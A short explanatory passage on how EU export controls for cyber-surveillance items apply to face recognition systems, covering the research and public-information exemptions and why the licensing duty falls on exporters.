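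How these provisions apply to face recognition is less clear. European Commission guidance from 2024 says that the technology has many other uses, such as confirming someone's identity, and does not automatically count as a cyber-surveillance item. A system that searches stored video for particular people could count if its developer specially designed it for covert surveillance. The benefits agency's matcher would probably fall outside the definition, even though it might contain the same robust network.

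The EU's controls on listed technology exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public. A university team can therefore normally publish a general defence and its code for anyone to download. A company that builds the defence into a covert surveillance system might need a licence to sell it to a foreign police force. This puts the legal duty on the exporter, who is more likely than the researchers to know the buyer and the intended use. But export rules do not apply to sales within the EU, and they work poorly if exporters do not check their customers carefully.
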